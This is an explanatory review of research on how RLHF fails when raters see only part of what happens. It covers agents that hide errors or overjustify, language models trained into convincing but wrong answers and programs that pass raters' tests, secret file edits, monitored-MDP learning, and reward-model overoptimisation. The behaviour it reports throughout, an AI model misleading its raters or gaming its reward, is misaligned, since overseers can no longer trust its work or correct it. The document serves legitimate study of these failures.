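| Policy | True value, 60% success | Looks worth, p = 0.2 | True value, 40% success | Looks worth, p = 0.9 |
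|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install with plain logging | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.52 | −2 | −1.24 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | −5.4 |

In the 40 per cent case, the agent learns overjustification: it attempts an installation that will probably fail, in full view, to prove that it isn't hiding anything. Training never teaches the agent to skip the installation, whatever the value of p, because hiding always looks at least 2 points better than skipping. Developers who discover deceptive inflation and tell their raters to be more suspicious may only replace it with overjustification.

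In the original version, Lang and colleagues apply the hiding penalty, r, only to failures, so the threshold is 5/(5 + r), which is again 5/6 when r = 1. They trained reward models on the choices of a simulated rater at many levels of penalty and suspicion, and the agent switched from hiding to plain logging at the predicted threshold.

Changing how the rater chooses would not always solve the problem either. Lang and colleagues describe three actions, of which the third is best. The second and third lead to results that look identical, except that the third occasionally leads to the first action's result instead. If the reward model scores the shared appearance higher, the second action scores highest because it produces that appearance every time. If the model scores the first action's result higher, the first action scores highest. So however the rater chooses between the two appearances,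 the third action never scores higher than both of the others.

### If developers knew what raters believed

Developers who knew the belief B could correct for the rater's limited view, by asking which returns would lead a rater with those beliefs to make those choices. Theorem 5.2 states how much this recovers. Even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of B, a return function G̃ fits the feedback exactly as well as the true G whenever

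G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

The constant c is harmless, as before. G′ is a change to the returns that lies in both the kernel of B (ker B) and the image of Γ (im Γ). A change lies in ker B if it averages to zero under the rater's belief for every possible observation, so the rater's valuations stay the same. It lies in im Γ if it comes from adding up rewards moment by moment, as reinforcement learning does to compute a return. Lang and colleagues call the set of all changes that meet both conditions the ambiguity.

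The installation example has this ambiguity. The rater never believes that a successful log came from an agent that was hiding its errors, so the rater's choices don't depend on the value of a success with hidden errors. Even a learner that knew the rater's beliefs perfectly could set that value at 4 or at 400 and predict every comparison equally well, but at 400 the best policy is to hide errors.

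In other cases, the learner can resolve the ambiguity even though the rater cannot tell two events apart. Lang and colleagues give a second installation example, in which a successful installation is silent by default and so looks the same as no attempt. Because returns are sums of rewards, the learner can work out the value of making no attempt from other runs that the rater sees clearly. The rater values a silent log at an average of the two possibilities, so the learner can then work out the value of a successful installation.

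As a proof of concept, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that modelled the rater's limited view, using a simulated rater in four small cases. The ordinary version never found the best policy, while the modified version found it in three cases. Remaining ambiguity in the feedback explains why both versions hid errors in the fourth. One of the three successes also had remaining ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck, so the theory explains only the other two.

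The learner in these tests was given an exact model of the simulated rater's beliefs, which developers will never have for a real person. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, but the proof applies only when there is no ambiguity. They also construct an ambiguous case in which modelling the rater can do worse than ordinary RLHF, because some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse policies.

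### Language models and hurried raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this problem, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training. Thirty-five raters had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a story was right, and could see the passage and the model's argument. Ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it on their own tests.

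After training, raters approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the outputs, depending on the set-up, but the outputs were barely more correct. The share of wrong outputs that raters accepted also rose. For answers about stories, it went from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with one trained on general chatbot preferences. For programs, it went from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so lack of effort doesn't explain the increase.

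A person with the full text but only three minutes is a borderline case between seeing too little and being unable to judge. The programs are a clearer case of partial observation, because a few tests show only how a program behaves on a few inputs. Wen and colleagues had noticed that their raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark, without using any human judgements. The trained model then wrote wrong programs that passed all three to five tests a rater tried. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, which made raters depend more on those tests. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, the model misled people far less often.

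The story results have not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never received the story. It received only a question, two answers and an argument, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training received a version of the story cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, it lacked the information needed to settle the question in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained models each gave a single letter, A or B, in about 98 per cent of their answers.

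They then repeated the training with the general reward model and made three main changes. They supplied the full story, used a newer language model that could read it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward no longer went up while accuracy went down. They tested only this setting and did not repeat the study with human raters.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but their own control experiment doesn't support that. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the added reasoning must matter too. They are more cautious about the programming result, where about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions were also cut short, and would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of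 the effect.

Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the judge used in training, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. This is a fair test of the theory. The judge could not see the evidence, so it rewarded arguments for how they sounded, and the arguments became more convincing to people without becoming more correct. But the human raters did have the story, and the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice. The story experiments show what can happen when the judge used in training sees almost nothing, but they are weak evidence that RLHF with an ordinary, hurried rater does the same.

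Other demonstrations share this limitation, because their designers chose to hide something from the rater. In one that Lang and colleagues list, a language model earns a high reward for giving the desired answer and secretly editing a file to make the answer appear true, so training makes the secret edits more common. In another, cited by Lang and Forré, a simulated overseer can't see whether an agent has reached a diamond, which is good, or a ghost, which is bad, and the agent learns to approach the ghost. Chandna and colleagues accept that some systems in real use have learned to mislead people, but say that this came from optimising feedback from users, who differ from paid annotators.

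### Recovering what the rater missed

The simplest remedy is to show raters more of what matters, as the white lines in the robot simulation did. The gain in accuracy when the story experiment's judge could read the full text suggests that this can help a great deal. But OpenAI had to notice the illusion before it could add the lines, and raters do not report an illusion that has fooled them.

Lang and Forré try to make better use of the feedback that raters already give. They argue that it is unrealistic to model a rater as holding probabilities over complete courses of events, because people think in features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. In their model, each feature has a fixed value. The true return is the sum of the values of the features that were present, and the rater's valuation is the same sum over the features the rater believes were present.

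For example, a rater gives 3 to a clip they believe shows a held ball, and 1 to a clip they believe shows a held ball and a scratched table. A developer who knows these beliefs can work out that holding the ball is worth 3 and scratching the table is worth −2. The rater also gives 3 to the hovering hand because they think it is holding the ball, so the developer credits those 3 points to holding the ball. The hand was not holding the ball, so its true return is 0.

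Lang and Forré prove that this removes all ambiguity if the rater's beliefs, across everything they are shown, cover the combinations of features that actually occur. If no clip ever leads the rater to believe that the table was scratched, the value of a scratch remains unknown. Developers could fix that by staging a clip with an obvious scratch. This is an advantage over ordinary RLHF because the rater has to recognise a scratch in at least one clip, but not in every clip that contains one.

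However, the last step of the example required the developer to know that the hand was not holding the ball. Developers can use the method to learn what raters value, but they need another source to establish what happened. A simulator can provide that information, but not for a robot in a real kitchen. Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from inside a large pretrained model, provided that a linear map can translate them into the rater's features. They call this proposal preliminary, and their paper is theoretical.

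Developers could also inspect a few runs fully, at high cost, and let raters judge the rest from a partial view. Lang and colleagues briefly mention this option and cite work by Mallen and Belrose on the best mix. How much it helps depends on how developers use the inspections. Take the installation example at 60 per cent success and p = 0.2, and suppose that the reward model simply averages the informed and uninformed valuations. If a share c of runs is fully inspected, the reward model scores hiding at 2.52(1 − c). This falls below plain logging's score of 1 only when c exceeds about 60 per cent, so developers would have to inspect most runs rather than a few.

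A few inspections can help much more if the raters learn the results. When an agent always hides its errors, every silent log that an inspector opens conceals a failure. Raters who learn this will raise p from 0.2 to nearly 1, and at p = 1 hiding looks worth only 0.6. But their new belief is accurate only while the agent behaves the same way. If it later skips an installation that would probably fail, the same raters will wrongly assume the silent log hides a failure, so the inspections have to continue as the policy changes.

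The remaining proposal is to ask the system itself what happened. A robot hand with touch sensors has evidence about whether it is holding the ball, whatever the camera shows. Getting a model to report what it knows about events that the rater can't see is called eliciting latent knowledge, after a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu. Raters who could get such reports would be much closer to full observation, but Lang and colleagues describe the problem as unsolved. One difficulty is that the model's internal concepts may not match a person's. Another is that approval is a poor way to train the answers, because a rater who sees what looks like a held ball will approve of a report that the ball is held. If developers train only on cases that raters can check, a model that reports the truth and one that reports what a rater would believe will give the same answers on those cases.

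Researchers can also look for the knowledge directly by training a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activity. An earlier probe had distinguished correct from flawed programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when its input contained a trigger. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own programming model, and it did little better than guessing. The probe may have missed information about which programs were wrong. But the model had only 7 billion parameters and was working on hard problems, so it may not have contained that information. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need test cases in which they already know that the model has the information.

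## Learning when the rater is away

An AI system cannot fool a rater who is away, but the rater cannot correct it either. According to Premise 3, advanced systems will often act without a rater, and some will keep learning while they do. In 2024, researchers at the University of Alberta introduced the monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP), a mathematical framework for this problem. Researchers can use it to work out when an agent can still learn the right behaviour and what the agent should do when it can't.

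### The task stays the same

An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions and rewards. The state is the agent's situation, such as where a kitchen robot is standing and which dishes are dirty. After each action, the agent receives a reward and the state changes. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. Later rewards count for less. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its value.

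This model assumes that the agent sees every reward. A Mon-MDP drops the assumption by adding a monitor, which stands for whatever delivers the reward to the agent, such as a person or a sensor. The monitor has its own states (the owner is home or out), and the agent may have actions that change them (calling the owner over). At each step, the environment produces a true reward, r_env, and the agent observes

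r_env, if the monitor is showing rewards

⊥, if it is not

The symbol ⊥ means "no reward observed" and is not a number. The monitor also produces its own reward, r_mon, which the agent always sees and which is often a penalty for being watched. The agent's goal is to maximise the discounted sum of r_env + r_mon, including every r_env it never saw.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the central idea with a supervisor who leaves. The agent stops observing rewards, but the task has not changed, because the supervisor would give the same rewards if present.

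Suppose the kitchen robot gets a reward of −5 for dropping a plate. It observes −5 if the owner is home and ⊥ if the owner is out, but the reward is −5 either way. The robot can therefore learn that dropping plates is bad while the owner is home and apply this when it is alone. It also gains nothing by saving its careless work for when the owner is out.

The standard model can fail in the same kitchen if we treat the owner's reaction in the evening as a delayed reward. If the robot sweeps up the pieces before the owner gets back, the reaction never comes, and breaking plates looks harmless. The Mon-MDP avoids this because the monitor affects only what the robot sees, not the value of the plate.

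### What a missing reward means

A missing reward (⊥) is easy to confuse with a reward of zero, but zero means that the action made no difference. If the robot records ⊥ as zero, dropping a plate while the owner is away looks no worse than putting it away safely, and better than dropping it in front of the owner.

Rare rewards are a different problem from hidden ones. In a game that gives a reward only at the end, the agent correctly observes zero reward at every earlier step, and the difficulty is finding the reward. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) point out in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* that an agent can receive informative rewards at nearly every step and still learn the wrong behaviour, because the few rewards that would change that behaviour are hidden.

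An unseen reward also differs from an unseen state. A robot that can't see inside a cupboard doesn't know what situation it is in. In a Mon-MDP, the robot may see the whole kitchen and still not know whether it did the right thing. Real robots will often face both problems at once.

### Solvable, unsolvable and hopeless

Whether an agent can learn the best policy depends on which rewards it could ever see. Suppose that two versions of a task differ only in a reward that the monitor never shows. The agent will observe the same things in both, whatever it does and however long it practises. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, summarise the resulting classification:

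- A task is solvable if at least one policy is best under every reward function that fits what the agent could observe.
- It is unsolvable if no single policy is best under all of them. The agent can then never know whether its policy is the right one.
- It is hopeless if any policy at all could be the best one, as when the agent never sees a single reward from the environment.

A task can still be solvable when a reward is hidden. For example, a robot's owner may never see what it does in a particular cupboard. If no possible reward in there would make opening the cupboard worthwhile, the robot's best policy is the same whatever that reward is.

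A simple method provably works for solvable tasks under certain conditions. The agent keeps a table of the average observed reward for each action in each state, and uses that average whenever the reward is missing. According to Mohammedalamen and Bowling, the proof requires that the agent can list the states and actions and keep returning to all of them, that every reward has some chance of being seen, and that the monitor is truthful, meaning it shows either the true reward or nothing. If these conditions hold, a rater who is often away slows learning but does not change what the agent eventually learns.

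This matters for premise 3 because it shows that a rater's absence defeats training only when there is some kind of case the rater never sees. A robot that works alone on most days can still learn to wash dishes, but it cannot learn from its own experience what the owner would think of its work in a cellar the owner never visits.

### Assuming the worst

Kazemipour and colleagues use a minimax rule for unsolvable tasks. The agent assumes that every reward it can never see has the lowest possible value and chooses the best policy under that assumption. In their illustration, an agent can move up to reach gold bars, right to reach a snake, or left to reach something it can never observe, which may be a snake or a treasure chest. The illustration has no reward values, but one of their test environments uses the same objects and assigns 0.1 to the gold, 1 to the treasure and −10 to the snake.

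With those values, the agent treats going left as worth −10 and takes the gold, so it never finds out what was on the left. Its caution leaves it 10.1 better off if there was a snake there and 0.9 worse off if there was treasure.

Whether this is sensible depends on how likely the treasure is. If its probability is q, going left is worth on average

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−10) = 11q − 10

which beats the gold when q is above about 0.92. At q = 0.99, going left would be worth 0.89, almost nine times as much as the gold. The minimax agent still refuses, because the rule takes no account of probability. That is reasonable when the agent has no basis for estimating q, but a household robot usually has some basis. It has seen many floors before it sees the cellar floor.

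The agent also needs a source for the lowest possible value. If the designers had set the limit at 0 because they hadn't thought of snakes, the agent would have assumed the left path was worth 0. It would still have taken the gold, but it would have gone left if the only alternative had been worth -0.1.

### Optimism about some rewards, pessimism about others

An agent that assumes the worst about everything it hasn't seen will never explore. Learning algorithms usually assume instead that unfamiliar actions are good, so that the agent tries them and learns whether they are. Kazemipour and colleagues needed to combine both assumptions in one agent.

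They started from an optimistic rule that adds a bonus to each estimated reward:

average observed reward + β/√N

N is the number of times the agent has observed that reward, and β sets the size of the bonus. If β is 1, the bonus is 1 after one observation and 0.1 after a hundred. (Similar bonuses cover uncertainty about the monitor and about how the state changes.) But if the monitor never shows the reward, the bonus doesn't shrink because N stays the same, so the agent keeps going back to the same action forever.

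The agent was therefore designed to assume the minimum value for any reward it has not yet seen. This stops the endless visits, but it also discourages the agent from pursuing rewards that it could see with some persistence. If a sensor works one time in twenty, the agent cannot tell from the first few failures whether the sensor ever works.

To fix that, they set aside some episodes purely for looking. In these, the agent ignores the task and pursues rewards it has never observed. After n failed attempts, it assumes that the chance of seeing the reward on the next attempt could be as high as

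1 − e^(−b/n)

where b sets how persistent it is. With b = 3, that is 26 per cent after 10 failures, 3 per cent after 100 and 0.3 per cent after 1,000, so the agent gradually gives up. In practice, the number of looking episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total, and the agent spends nearly all of its time on the task.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that this works within a finite time. With high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of the best cautious policy at all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out logarithmic factors, that number is at most on the order of

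|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the longest an episode can last, and ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of observing a reward. The new element is ρ. If a rater who used to respond every time now responds one time in twenty, the limit becomes twenty times as large. In a simpler setting, they show that no algorithm could do much better on this point.

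The limit is far too large to predict training time. When γ is 0.99, dividing by (1 − γ)⁵ alone makes it ten billion times larger. The team tuned the algorithm by hand instead of using the values from the proof. The guarantee is also relative to the minimax policy, so an agent that always leaves the treasure behind fully satisfies it.

In the grid with the gold, the snake and the treasure, the agent had to press a button to see its rewards and lost 0.2 in reward for each step it was monitored. The agent found the best cautious policy even when the monitor worked only 5 per cent of the time. It needed about 30 per cent fewer steps when the team told it in advance how the monitor behaved, which suggests that developers should tell a system when raters are available, if they know. Across 48 further benchmark tasks, the method beat the previous best algorithm in 43 and matched it in the other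 five.

However, the hidden cells in that grid really were worth −10, so pessimism was correct by design. The experiment showed that the agent could be cautious, but not how much reward it would lose by being too cautious. The older algorithm began with random guesses about the hidden cells, and Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that it would eventually find the cautious policy too if it began with pessimistic ones.

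### A robot that waters plants

These methods keep a separate count for every state, which is impossible in any realistic home. Mohammedalamen and Bowling therefore used neural networks, which can apply what they learn in one state to similar ones. Their simulated robot moves around a 10 × 10 grid with eight plants, each fully dry, partly dry or wet. By their count, even this small world has more than 10²¹ states. The robot receives a reward of 1 for watering a dry or partly dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. An episode lasts 100 steps, and at each step there is a 5 per cent chance that one of the plants becomes drier.

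In the first experiment, the robot could ask to be monitored at any step. Asking carried a penalty of 0.2 and revealed the true reward for that step. The best policy is to water the plants properly and never ask, but the robot can only learn how to do that by asking first.

They compared three learners, all with the same type of network:

| How the learner treats a missing reward | What it learned to do | Score |
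|---|---|---|
| Fills it in with a reward model | Soon stopped asking | 20.0 |
| Counts it as zero | Asked all the time | 14.3 |
| Discards the step | Asked when it watered | −0.9 |

(The score is the area under the training curve at each learner's best settings, so it rewards both quick learning and good final performance.)

The reward model learned from the steps where the robot had asked for feedback, then predicted the rewards for all the other steps. Its only inputs were the state of the room and the robot's action, so it had to predict the same reward for the same action in the same state whether or not anyone was watching. This design enforced the principle that the task stays the same when nobody is there.

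The learner that counted missing rewards as zero had a reason to ask when it watered, because watering a dry plant earned 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it asked and apparently nothing if it didn't. This doesn't explain why it also asked while moving, when asking only reduced its reward by 0.2. The learner that discarded unrated steps never learned how much reward watering earned without a monitor, so it kept asking whenever it watered.

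The successful learner used its reward model much as RLHF does, except that the model learned from exact rewards instead of comparisons.

When training continued beyond about six million steps, the agent's performance fell and it began asking again. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect plasticity loss, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes less able to learn, but they call the evidence preliminary. The policy got worse although nothing in the task had changed, which is a reason for caution about systems that keep learning with little feedback.

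### Half a room, then a cactus

In the next experiment, the robot could no longer ask. The monitor covered only the left half of the room, and the robot never saw a reward on the right.

This task is formally unsolvable, because nothing the robot observes can rule out that plants on the right should be left dry. An agent that kept a table of rewards and followed the minimax rule would assume a reward of −1 for everything it did on the right, so it would stay on the left and never water the plants on the right.

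The robot with the reward model watered the plants on both sides almost equally well. Mohammedalamen and Bowling measured how well the model generalized by dividing its average squared error on unmonitored cases by its error on monitored ones. The ratio was 1.004, so its predictions were about as accurate on the unmonitored right side as on the monitored left. The learner that counted missing rewards as zero watered only the plants on the left and often spilled water on the floor.

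The reward model had no more evidence about the right half of the room than the minimax agent had, but it gave the same value to things that looked alike, which was correct here. The robot's view was centred on itself, so a plant on the right looked much like a plant on the left, apart from the position of the walls.

Then they added four cacti to the unmonitored half, alongside four ordinary plants. Watering a cactus gave a reward of −1. The robot's input distinguished the two, encoding an ordinary plant as [1, 1, 0] and a cactus as [0, 1, 1]. But the robot had never seen a reward for watering a cactus, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralisation. A robot that watered each plant and each cactus in that half once would earn 4 − 4 = 0, no more than the cautious agent that never went there.

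The reported error ratio for this experiment is about two billion, but the figure means little. The denominator is the error on monitored cases, which was close to zero, so the ratio is enormous. It keeps rising as the model improves on those cases, even if its mistake about cacti gets no worse. The stated uncertainty is thousands of times larger than the ratio.

### Caution from disagreement

An agent that uses minimax caution waters no plants in the unmonitored half, while one that trusts the reward model waters the cacti. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tried a method in between, called k-of-N, which is cautious only where reward models disagree. They trained 500 reward models on the same monitored data from different random starting points. The method repeatedly draws N of these models and trains the policy on the average of the k lowest predictions.

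Suppose ten models predict the reward for watering an unfamiliar plant, and seven predict 1 and three predict −1. The average of all ten is 0.4, so a 10-of-10 policy waters it. The five lowest average −0.2, so a 5-of-10 policy doesn't, and neither does a 1-of-10 policy, which uses only the lowest prediction, −1. For an ordinary plant, all ten models predict about 1, so every policy waters it.

They tested this in a "botanical garden". The monitored half now held both plants and cacti, and the unmonitored half also held four plants of types that the robot had never seen. The table gives the average number of waterings per episode:

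| | One reward model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants, monitored half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary plants, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| New type [1, 0, 0] | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| New type [1, 1, 1] | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

(All the policies almost never watered the other three new types.)

With a single reward model, the robot watered the type [1, 0, 0] about as often as ordinary plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that this type looked like a "super-plant" because its code is the exact opposite of a cactus's. The most cautious policy watered it about a fifth as often, which is their main evidence that the method works.

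The 10-of-10 policy, which averages all the models and has no bias towards bad outcomes, accounts for about 85 per cent of this reduction, from 4.01 to 1.23. The figure of 4.01 is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.81 to 8.02. Caution accounts for only the remaining fall, from 1.23 to 0.75. It also modestly reduced the watering of ordinary plants, by about 12 per cent in both halves.

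The models also had an advantage over the earlier robot because they had seen cacti in the monitored half and had learned that watering some things is bad. Models that have only seen thirsty plants might all mistake a cactus for a thirsty plant, and the k-of-N method can't help when every model makes the same mistake. So the result does not show that the method would have protected the cacti in the previous experiment.

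### When to ask for a rater

An agent can often do something about a missing reward, such as calling the owner or waiting until they are home. In active reinforcement learning, the agent can ask to see a reward but takes a penalty for asking. Parisi and colleagues describe this as a simpler case of the Mon-MDP, because the penalty is fixed and the agent always gets a true answer. In other Mon-MDPs, asking may take several steps and may fail.

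Agents that explore optimistically do not learn to ask for feedback by themselves. Parisi and colleagues give the example of a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large coin at the far end. The agent can see what the coins are worth only if it first pushes a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are extremely valuable, so it takes the nearer one. It never pushes the button, because it expects only the penalty from doing so. It therefore never sees the reward that would correct its assumption, and it takes the small coin every time.

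Their solution separates exploring from earning reward. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, including actions such as pushing the button. Whenever log(t)/N is above a threshold, where t is the number of steps so far and N is the lowest count, the agent goes to the state with that count and tries the action. If the threshold is 1, the agent explores at step 1,000 if the lowest count is below 7, and at step 1,000,000 if it is below 14. It will therefore keep pushing the button no matter how bad that looks, but less and less often.

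This makes sure that the agent asks, but it doesn't tell us whether asking is worth the price. A simple case shows what that depends on. Suppose a robot will meet the same new type of plant T times. Watering it is worth 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If p is at least one half, a robot that never asks should water it every time, and earns 2p − 1 per plant on average. A robot that pays c to see the result the first time can stop if the result is bad, so it averages p on each later plant. Its total gain from asking is

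(T − 1)(1 − p) − c

At a price of 0.2, asking is worthwhile at p = 0.6 if the robot will meet at least one more plant of this kind, but at p = 0.99 only if it will meet more than twenty. If it will never meet another, asking after it acts is a waste of money however unsure it is, because the answer comes too late to affect what it does, so it would need to ask before acting.

An agent should therefore seek a rater when it is unsure, when the answer could change its behaviour, and when it expects to face the same choice again. It should also try new things only while the rater is present. But it is hard for an agent to know when it is unsure. The robot that watered the cacti had no sign that anything was wrong, because its reward model predicted a good result. A robot with several reward models could call its owner when their predictions differ, but this wouldn't work if the models all made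 the same mistake.

### What the framework leaves out

All of these experiments used small grid worlds with a handful of actions. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's robot experiment is the most realistic, but they leave continuous movement and tests on real robots to future work. They also warn against relying on such methods alone and intend them to complement human judgement.

The assumption that the monitor is truthful is also strong. If a rater mistakes a hovering hand for a grasp, the agent sees a false reward and the proofs no longer apply. The reward model learns the mistake from monitored cases and extends it to unmonitored ones. Averaging many models would not help, because they would all have learned from the same false rewards.

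The framework also assumes the reward describes the task completely. If the owner cares about scratched floors but the reward covers only plants, the robot will scratch the floor whether or not anyone is watching, and asking for more rewards won't reveal the problem.

Finally, the true reward for a given action in a given state never changes, so the best policy in the first plant experiment is to stop asking. In a real home, the owner may buy a cactus or decide that the ferns need less water, and a robot that has learned never to ask would not find out.

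## Whether lessons from rated cases hold in unrated ones

According to premise 4, what a system learns from rated cases does not reliably carry over to unrated ones. Three separate failures could cause this.

The reward model may be wrong about unfamiliar behaviour. If the longer answer was better in every comparison raters made, the reward model may learn that length is good in itself and score a rambling ten-page answer above a clear paragraph. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give this example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and had seen trained policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. The reward model for the robot that watered cacti had the same weakness.

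Training may also steer a policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose the reward model scores one answer in a thousand, at random, far too highly. A policy that writes one answer to each question will rarely submit an overrated one. But if it writes a thousand answers and submits the one with the highest score, it will submit an overrated answer about 63 per cent of the time.

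A policy may learn the wrong goal even when every reward was correct. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when they put the coin somewhere else.

A perfect reward model would score every behaviour correctly, including unfamiliar ones, so it would not overrate long answers or contain errors that an agent could learn to exploit. But it would not have changed what the CoinRun agent learned, because the rewards in training were already correct. It would help only if the agent kept learning after the coin was moved, since an agent that had stopped learning would keep running past the coin.

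### Over-optimisation

Collecting enough human ratings to track true quality throughout training is too expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

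The gold score rose at first and later fell. To describe the curve, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

and for best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, it followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

α sets how much the policy gains from optimisation, and β sets how soon the gains turn into losses. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it with n up to 60,000.

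With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula for reinforcement learning gives:

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

(A score of 0 is the starting policy's average, and 1 is one standard deviation of the gold scores.)

The policy performs best at d = 2.7, so training should stop there. At 7.4 the policy is no better than before training, and at 10 it is much worse. Developers can't detect this decline from the small reward model's score, which keeps rising roughly in proportion to d. They can find the peak only by collecting new judgements from the raters.

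With a better reward model, the gold score peaks higher and after more optimization. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β and almost the same α. If β falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the example, the best stopping point moves from 2.7 to about 20, and the gold score there rises from 1.36 to 5.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the gold score falls mainly because of answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, which become more common as optimisation continues. Random error in the reward model does not explain the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that the reward model scores 4 points above average then has an expected gold score 2 points above average. The policy's gold score rises half as much as its reward model score, so more optimisation still helps.

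The penalty on drift did not solve this, because the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was about the same with the penalty as without it. The penalty therefore worked like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so the more capable policy did not exploit the reward model sooner. But they compared only two sizes, and neither policy was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They expect their formulas may break down for systems that are.

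Fresh comparisons should help more. If developers split the training into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of

β d log k

At d = 5 in the example, four rounds would raise the gold score from 0.98 to about 4.4. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. But the estimated gain fits the results of Christiano and colleagues, whose Atari agents did poorly when they kept learning from a reward model that received no new comparisons.

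Methods without a separate reward model over-optimise too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted results from methods that train the policy directly on preferences. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so their results support the rise and fall in quality more strongly than the exact formula.

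### How much more feedback buys

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the gold score, but they could not find a simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, so it raises the possible gain by only about 41 per cent.

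The tests of M used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak gold scores closely, and much better than one in which the gain grows with the square root of M. But it fitted only slightly better than plain log M in most tests, and slightly worse in some. The experiments therefore support quickly diminishing returns more strongly than they support the square root in the formula.

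The theory contains an extreme version of premise 4. It treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other, so comparing some answers gives no information about the rest. Real reward models do better. Aouad and colleagues tested theirs on 128 prompts outside the training data, and the models still picked out better answers. However, these prompts were new but not harder, and a model made all the judgements instead of people.

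### A small error can hide a bad policy

Developers usually measure a reward model's error as an average over data like its training data. That average can be tiny even when training a policy against the reward model would produce terrible behavior.

Suppose one answer in 100,000 contains advice that would injure the user. Its true value is −1, but the reward model scores it at 2. The reward model scores all the other answers correctly, between 0 and 1. The reward model's average error is only 0.00003, and a test on a few thousand answers would probably include no dangerous ones. But the policy that maximises the reward model's score gives the dangerous answer every time.

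A stricter limit on the average error doesn't rule this out. For any limit above zero, the dangerous answer can be so rare in the data that the average error stays below the limit even when that answer is misjudged. The average weights each mistake by how often the answer appears, but the optimiser has to find the answer only once.

Developers can guarantee a limit on how far the selected policy falls short of the best one if their data cover every possible answer. If each answer makes up at least a share m of the data and the average error is ε, the error on any single answer is at most ε/m, so the shortfall is at most 2ε/m. If m is 1/100,000, keeping the shortfall below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.0000005. Open-ended text has far more than 100,000 possible answers, so m is much smaller and the required error is too low to reach in practice.

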